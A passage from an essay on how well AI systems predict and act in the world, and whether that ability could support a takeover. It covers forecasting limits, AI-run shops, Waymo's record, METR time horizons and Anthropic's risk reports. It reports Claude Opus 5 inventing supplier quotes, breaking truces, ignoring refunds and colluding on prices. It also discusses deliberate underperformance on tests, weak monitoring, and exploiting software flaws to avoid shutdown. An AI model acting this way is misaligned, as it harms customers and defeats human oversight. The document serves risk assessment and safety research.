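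Researchers can estimate a ceiling on accuracy by giving prediction programs more and more data and seeing where their accuracy levels off, or by simulating the same situation many times and measuring how much the outcomes differ. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, used both methods to study how many times people on Twitter would pass on a link. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. R² is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction.

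The study began with 852 million tweets. Predicting a tweet's success from its topic alone gave an R² below 0.05, and basic facts about the sender gave almost 0.2. Adding the sender's past success raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. More information then made hardly any difference. This suggests that much of the remaining variation was luck, though R² would also level off if the researchers lacked some important kind of data.

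The simulation separates luck from ignorance more cleanly. Martin and colleagues built an artificial network of seven million users and released the same link from the same user 1,000 times. Nothing known beforehand could explain why one of these identical links spread further than another, so the ceiling is

R² = 1 − (average variance among identical starts ÷ total variance)

The ceiling was 0.93 when all links were equally catchy. When catchiness varied by just 15%, it fell to 0.60, even for a forecaster who knew exactly how catchy each link was. Small errors in that knowledge lowered it further. Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is probably not far above the 0.48 they achieved. But that conclusion depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter, since the room for improvement is 0.12 if the ceiling is 0.60 and 0.45 if it is 0.93.

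Individual lives are even harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers tried to predict how American children would be doing at 15 from data collected between birth and age nine. They had 12,942 pieces of information about each family. The best predictions of school grades had an R² of 0.19.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the error into two parts:

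prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences between people who look identical in the data, while learning error comes from misjudging the average outcome for such people. One boy, called Charles in the study, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He was attending an online school, and that term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then made him work upstairs again and his grades recovered. The data used for the prediction ended when he was nine, so no program could have found this in it.

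Irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of data. Somebody who had visited Charles's basement might have predicted his grades quite well. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, a source that surveys usually leave out. Its predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. More data can also make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived, so no program could learn from examples of each.

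A paperclip maximiser with cameras and access to people's messages would therefore have a higher limit on its predictive accuracy than a survey researcher. It could also watch events as they developed, and Martin and colleagues note that predictions made after a process has begun are generally much better than those made beforehand. For example, a film's total takings are easier to predict after its opening weekend. This would help a machine that tested its letters on a few suppliers first, but it would not help one attempting a coup.

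Neither study measured the limit on how accurately elections, wars or government decisions can be forecast, so it remains unknown how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be. If machines surpassed superforecasters on such questions, that would show that improvement was possible. If their accuracy failed to improve for years despite better models, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting.

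### What a planner would also need

Tournament questions are usually about whether something will happen, but a planner has to predict what will happen if it takes one action rather than another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI systems had not yet matched top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than an average clever person. The Institute is working on a new test.

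Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner, for the same reason that rust could mislead the machine that inspected wire. Factories with guards may have more break-ins because owners hire guards where thieves are active, but dismissing the guards would lead to even more. The planner needs a causal forecast, which estimates the difference the guards make. Alexander suggests that a machine could come close to one by also accounting for factors such as local crime and the value of the stock. Ten such yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

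Causal forecasts are hard to score because we can't rerun history with one thing changed. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a computer game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. They save a game, change one thing, let the computer play on, and compare the result with the forecasts. So far they have tried switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury, but they describe these trials as demonstrations, not a full test.

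The same game makes long-range forecasts quick to check. On yes-or-no questions, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 when forecasting 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts at 150 and 210 turns were worse on average than that. The forecasts were also overconfident. In a related analysis of the longest-range questions, the model gave a level that each treasury had only a 10% chance of ending below, and about half of the treasuries ended below it. These models are older than the ones that caught up with superforecasters, and results from a game may not carry over to the real world, but a planner that made the same mistake about its own supplies could easily run out of steel.

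Real long-range forecasts take years to check. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One put the chance at 7% and the other at 8.8%, while a human superforecaster put it at 5–10%. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, since all three could have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake. Alexander also reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September. A paperclip maximiser with the same bias would underestimate how soon it would face a stronger rival.

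Tournament forecasters also have almost no influence on the events they predict, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be trying to change them. Its influence would make some forecasts easier. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book on prediction, as saying that the only sure way to know where somebody will be tomorrow is to make them be there. A machine that controlled the factory gates would know who was going to be inside. Other forecasts would become harder, because people who noticed what the machine was doing would change their plans. Freeciv can't test this well, since its computer opponents follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. In a closer test, the machine would choose an action, forecast how people trying to stop it would respond, and then carry the action out. Researchers could do this in a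 game with human players, but not with a real steelworks or government.

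## Systems observed acting in the real world

Companies have let AI agents run small shops and have put thousands of driverless cars on public roads, though nobody has let a machine run a steelworks while people tried to stop it. Both jobs require understanding objects and people at the same time, for weeks or years, and mistakes have consequences. The shops also resemble the paperclip scenario in that the agents' instructions were to make money.

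### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs had a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

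The shop lost money. Claude was good at finding suppliers and refused to sell harmful things. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and charged $3 for a cola that employees could get free from the fridge next door. Customers also talked it into discounts. One employee asked why it gave employees 25% off when they made up nearly all its customers. Claude agreed with the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

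Claude could presumably have explained in an exam why a shop shouldn't sell below cost, but when it ran a shop for a month, it didn't reliably act on such knowledge. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, a problem few examiners would have thought to test for. Anthropic never found out exactly what triggered this.

A follow-up with the same main title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and extra machines in New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Human businesses use similar procedures, so some of the improvement came from the people who designed the shop's rules, not from the agent understanding trade better.

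Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Anthropic's explanation is that both agents used the same underlying model and so shared many blind spots. An agent that only designed and ordered merchandise was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate. This fits the earlier evidence that copies of a model can divide up work but are poor at catching each other's mistakes.

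The employees kept finding new ways to fool the AI shopkeeper. One of them convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the chief executive. The shopkeeper then confused this with a vote on who should run the business, and announced that a member of staff had won. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters also tested the system and talked an agent into giving away its entire stock.

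Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't necessarily have that weakness, so the shop is better evidence of how current models behave than of how easily people could fool a machine that pursued only its own goal.

### A year in a simulation

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. The model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, and Epoch AI says that even the top models make only a small fraction of this. The $63,000 is an estimate rather than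 a score that people achieved, so it isn't a human baseline.

In a competitive version of the simulation, three models ran vending machines on a busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

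Some of Opus 5's methods were dishonest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the third model, Kimi K3. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. It also identified price fixing as possibly illegal but later proposed similar arrangements.

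Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of the deception and power-seeking that earlier Claude models had shown, though Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels and performed worse than before. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model, Fable 5, a step back towards the earlier behaviour.

Telling a model to maximise one quantity can therefore lead it to deceive people. This doesn't require superhuman understanding, since market traders have long invented rival offers. But no real customer lost money in these runs, and the models may have treated the business as a game in which bluffing is normal. A simulation also contains mostly problems its designers anticipated, and they might not have anticipated a disputed vote about the chief executive's name.

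### A shop on a street

In 2026, Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude, a credit card, internet access and the job of opening a store. An SFGATE reporter quoted on Slashdot visited after five months and found an odd mixture of books, board games and soap dispensers, and no other customers. Luna had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and its sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

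Luna depended on its human staff in ways that a list of its decisions would not show. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Models made the same kind of visual mistake in Humanity's First Exam, but in the shop it led to an instruction, which the clerk knew not to follow. He also ignored some requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Still, he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

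In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it. One of the founders, quoted in *When an AI agent opens a new store*, thinks Luna can do each of a manager's tasks separately but may lack a strategic element that profit requires. That lack would be a serious weakness in a takeover, which is a much longer sequence of tasks than running a shop.

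Luna's losses are hard to interpret because nobody opened an identical shop with a human manager. New shops often lose money at first, and some of the $40,000 presumably paid for stock and furnishings. The other founder said in June that people couldn't run the office vending machine much better than the AI now does (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). He may be right, but his company offers software for running businesses with AI agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The businesses are also tiny. Seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms had sold just over $14,000 of goods in total by August 2025 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025).

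The public record of these shops is also selective. Anthropic and Andon Labs chose which incidents from the office shops to publish, and journalists have more reason to write about an AI shopkeeper that claims to be wearing a blazer than about one that manages its stock competently for a month. We therefore can't estimate how often agents go wrong by counting published stories.

### Driverless cars

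Driverless cars provide a far larger record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's count, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together, the figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or roughly one every 1.5 million miles, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, or roughly one every 260,000 miles.

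An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

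Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises two other difficulties in Sataua's article. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so much of the record describes systems that are no longer on the road. Remote staff also help cars that run into problems, so the record partly reflects their work. Even a fair comparison with average drivers would not establish superhuman understanding, because some drivers are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car that always paid attention would beat the average without understanding traffic any better than a sober person.

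Several recent failures involved situations that most drivers easily understand. California's regulators said that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, and that another had tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November 2026 the regulators barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already paused freeway rides once that year, after similar incidents in May, and had made changes before gradually resuming them in July.

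Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives 3,871. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

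An earlier fix may not have worked either. Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025, after its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

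Waymo reported no collisions in the recent freeway incidents or in its recall filing about school buses, so such incidents don't count against it in crash comparisons. A car can misunderstand what a police officer wants and still have an excellent safety record if nobody is hit.

### Unusual situations in a takeover

Like the later shopkeepers, which handled ordinary sales well but fell for unusual requests, the cars handle ordinary traffic better than people do but sometimes misjudge a closed lane. A good average can almost completely hide such failures. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in all situations, while a machine makes a tenth as many in ordinary situations and ten times as many in unusual ones. The machine makes 80% fewer mistakes than people overall if 1% of situations are unusual, but about five times as many if half are. It does worse than people once more than about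 9% of situations are unusual.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a machine's record in ordinary life is a poor guide to how it would perform in a takeover. Some stages would be fairly ordinary. Millions of people rent servers and sell things, so a machine has plenty of examples to learn from. Running a steelworks is also mostly repeated work, although running one without people would be new. Overcoming human opposition would be the most unusual stage, because there are no records of a machine doing it and opponents would create unfamiliar situations on purpose, as Anthropic's employees did for fun.

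A machine could reduce the problem by staying with routine activities for as long as possible and paying people to deal with the rest. Many mistakes would also do little harm, as when Luna's clerk ignored the request about the electrical cover. But a mistake that revealed what the machine was trying to do could end the attempt, and copies of the machine would tend to make the same mistake. Waymo had to recall its whole fleet because the cars share their software, whereas thousands of human drivers would not all misread a hand signal in the same way. Shared software also means that one good correction can fix every car, though the school bus case suggests that finding it may take several attempts.

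Better models may handle unfamiliar situations better, and the office shop improved considerably within a year, but its opponents were colleagues and reporters who challenged it for fun, without a budget or any legal power. California's regulators did have legal power, and Waymo took its cars off the freeways when they ordered it to. The cars had no goal that gave them a reason to resist. A paperclip maximiser would have such a goal, but unlike the agents in these shops and cars so far, it would also have to deal with people who could cut off its electricity, freeze its bank accounts and compare what it had told each of them.

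## Assessing the ability before any system has it

People would want to know well in advance if a machine was close to having the abilities a takeover needs, while they could still cut off its electricity. Nobody can directly test whether a machine could take over the world, but examiners could assess one ability at a time. They would pick a stage of the scenario, name an ability it requires, and choose a measure with a human baseline and an estimated ceiling. Then they would set a threshold, get the best performance possible from today's systems, project the trend, and write down what would prove them wrong.

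### Choosing an ability and a measure

In the second stage of the scenario, the machine gains money and computers. It could earn money by writing and selling software if it could finish large projects without human help. Examiners could measure this ability by the machine's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the machine completes 50% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

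METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model completes half of 27-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and about 9% of tasks that take a person 270 hours.

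The people who set this human baseline average about five years' experience, but they start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would. Someone who already knew it might be much faster. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so the horizon isn't the length of time a model can work alone. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate the figures' precision.

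Time horizons have no obvious ceiling, because a task can always be longer. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wonders whether the concept of a time horizon stops making sense for tasks that take several weeks. A school test with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks, and a year-long software project may be a series of shorter ones. If so, a machine that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might complete a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

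RE-Bench, a related test, does have an estimated ceiling. It consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting program gets 0 and the result human experts achieved gets 1. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible average is about 1.82. The best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, though on only five of the seven problems. On those figures, AI had passed the experts and covered about a sixth of the distance between their score and the estimated maximum.

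### Fixing a threshold

Examiners should fix the threshold before they see any results, so that nobody can move it afterwards. They might choose 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, assuming that a machine that finished half of all year-long projects could run a software business by itself. That assumption is debatable, but everybody would know what counted as reaching the threshold.

A 50% success rate may be enough for selling software, because the machine can sell the programs that work and throw away the rest. It would be far too low for a secret plan. If a plan had ten steps and each worked half the time, the whole plan would work about once in a thousand attempts, and the first failure might alert the owners. To assess whether a model could carry out such a plan, examiners would want to know the length of task it completes 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure because measuring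 it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

### Getting the best performance

A model's score depends partly on its instructions and tools. Before a full test, METR tries the model on a few practice tasks, chooses the software the model will work through, and fixes avoidable failures. Reviewers also check for attempts that passed by cheating.

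Even careful examiners can miss a good way of using a model. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute opened ForecastBench to outside teams. Cassi AI entered a system built on o3 and GPT-5, two models the Institute had already tested, and scored better than the Institute had with either. Among other additions, Cassi compared each forecast with the market price and let a model reconsider if the two were far apart. According to Bastani and colleagues, this improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The best models had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, so this step matched about eight months of progress.

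### Projecting the trend

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's estimates in November. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the wait for any threshold is

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

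Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Months to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 estimate | 22 | Autumn 2028 |
| 5 months | A moderate slowdown | 31 | Summer 2029 |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate of the trend since 2019 | 43 | Summer 2030 |

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the present horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would move the date by only about four months. METR (2026) also corrected a mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, in the worst cases by enough to shift the date by about a month. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's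 analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, a possible bias that remains untested.

We can't predict from past data when growth will slow. METR finds that steady doubling fits its results well, but a curve that later levels off looks the same at first. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, estimated that the rate of improvement was about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so improvement had not slowed by November.

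### Stating what would overturn the result

The examiners might agree to withdraw their projection if two updates in a row implied a doubling time of more than seven months, or if models did much worse in ordinary work than in tests.

There is already evidence of the second problem. METR found that agents score much lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon grew equally fast, performance on real projects would lag about a year and a half behind performance on the tests. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly, which would make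 the lag longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because he uses horizons inferred from another index, not ones METR measured.

The projection could also be too slow. At the present rate, models would have an 80-hour horizon in less than six months. If Cotra's suggestion about dividing up long projects is right, a team of copies might then finish a year-long project well before any single copy had a 2,000-hour horizon. But each copy would still fail half of all 80-hour tasks, so examiners would have to test the team directly.

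### How well projections have done

ForecastBench is a good test of projection because the Forecasting Research Institute published dates in advance. It first expected AI systems to match superforecasters in October 2026, then revised the date to November. The November date was based on a gap of 0.017 and a improvement of 0.015 in the best score over a year. At that rate, the gap would take a little over a year to close. The Institute gave a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. It reported likely parity in July 2026, four months before its central date and well within the range.

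The separate projections for the two halves of the test were even more accurate. Bastani and colleagues expected parity in June on questions generated from public records, and the Institute reported it in May. They expected parity in August on market questions, and one named system had passed the superforecasters' median by July. But these projections covered a year or less, on a test that people had already run many times.

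People can take more than a trend into account, but their forecasts have a mixed record. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people with a strong interest in AI predicted its progress in 2025. Their median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skill they expected 62%, and models reached 82%. They did worst on the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. Test scores seem easier to predict than what people will do with the systems that achieve them.

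Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

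Cotra's experience shows that simply making every forecast earlier would be a mistake. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but her original forecast now looks better than the revised one.

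A single ability can also jump ahead of a smooth overall trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released only to selected organisations in April 2026, was much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put it about seven months ahead of trend, though the practical gain in finding new flaws was unclear. A paperclip maximiser might exploit such flaws to avoid being switched off, so a jump in this ability could matter more to the scenario than a model's average score.

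Judging by this record, a projection one year ahead may be wrong by several months. The projection to 2,000 hours looks about two to four years ahead, and nobody has yet been able to check a projection of that length based on the present speed of progress.

### Why software may be a poor guide

A programmer can run a program, change a line and run it again within a minute. A steelmaker may have to wait hours for a furnace to cool before trying again, and an official who has turned down a bribe will remember the first attempt. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects time horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

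Training methods may widen these differences. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when a program can recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did less well on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

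A long time horizon is therefore good evidence about the software business but weak evidence about the steelworks or the town council. Examiners would have to repeat the procedure for each of those settings. To assess repair work, for example, they could introduce a hundred unfamiliar faults into an old production line and compare the machine's robots with an experienced maintenance crew. They would need several years of such results to project a trend.

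### Arguments from inability

An *inability argument* holds that a system is safe for now because it lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm. If a takeover required year-long projects and the factory's machine could manage only 27-hour ones, its owners could keep it running without knowing whether it had a hidden goal of turning the Earth into paperclips. The argument is useful because abilities are easier to test than goals, but it no longer holds once the machine has the ability.

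Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low as of July 2026. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or to be severely misaligned, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published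 evidence suggested.

METR's agreement therefore depends mostly on the part of the argument that weakens with every new model. As abilities grow, the other parts would have to improve quickly to keep the risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, points out that Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

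An inability argument can also reach the right conclusion from poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, but accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. The lack of such reports became evidence only after the model had been in use for some time, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

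A model can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that the results could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on the trend, the model's mistakes in difficult tasks, and a little extra information from Anthropic. Once a model has solved most of the hard tasks, evaluators who argue that it lacks an ability have to rely on the kind of projection that their argument might otherwise have been used to check.

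A test can miss an ability because its instructions are poor, as the gains from Cassi's extra step suggest. A model might also underperform on purpose if it could tell that it was being tested. And an ability might arrive so suddenly that no test gives warning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic that its latest model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic also lists sudden changes in ability as a limitation of its risk report.

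### How much warning a safety margin gives

Developers can allow for such problems by acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a company promises to stop and add protections when a model's time horizon reaches 200 hours, a tenth of the examiners' threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold increase takes 12 months, so the company appears to have a year to act.

The company could lose much of that year. It would lose about four months if the measured horizon were too short by a factor of 2.3, and another seven from a jump like Mythos Preview's. That would leave less than three weeks, and METR needs at least one or two weeks just to run its time-horizon test. The calculation doesn't include the eight months that better instructions might add to the loss.

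Faster progress would shrink the margin further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential Anthropic data to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the time horizon's doubling time halved again, a tenfold margin would last six months instead of 12.

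Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the company's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, so uncertainty about whether a model has crossed it uses up some of that time. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the risk of losing control is hard to limit confidently even a few months ahead, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it.

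### Asking experts

Examiners could also ask experts when machines will have broad superhuman ability. Their answers currently differ by more than 20 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, considers AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as hard a milestone. It gives a 35–65% chance that this will happen before 2028.

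The different wording can't explain the gap, because the group with the harder milestone gave the earlier date. Timing may explain some of it, since the panel answered in April and May, before AI systems caught up with superforecasters or solved a Millennium Prize problem. The two groups also reason differently about the speed of progress. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, a date based on past trends will be too late.

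Todd's review is a reason to expect the milestone before the panel's dates, since recent forecasts by both experts and superforecasters have been too late. But those forecasts were wrong about the next year or two, and we can't infer from those errors whether a date more than 20 years away is wrong by two years or by 20. The AI Futures Project's dates are also unstable. Its forecasters now all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before they updated their forecasts, even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

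Neither milestone matches the paperclip scenario closely. The panel's definition excludes jobs that are mainly physical, so a machine could meet it without being able to repair a conveyor belt. A machine could also take over through an advantage in numbers and speed long before it surpassed top experts at everything.

### What Go can tell us about headroom

People can study a field for a long time and still be far from the best possible performance. They had studied Go for thousands of years, but nobody could tell from watching champions how much better play could get. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to nil against an earlier version of AlphaGo, which had itself beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

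The score of 100 to nil doesn't measure how much better AlphaGo Zero played, however, because a Go player who finishes every game half a point ahead wins all of them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that all measures of AI have this kind of problem, since no scale exists on which each extra unit always means the same improvement. In a takeover, a small advantage would matter most where the winner gets everything, as in a race to find a flaw in a security system before the defenders repair it. It would matter much less in making steel, where a machine that was 2% better would make about 2% more steel.

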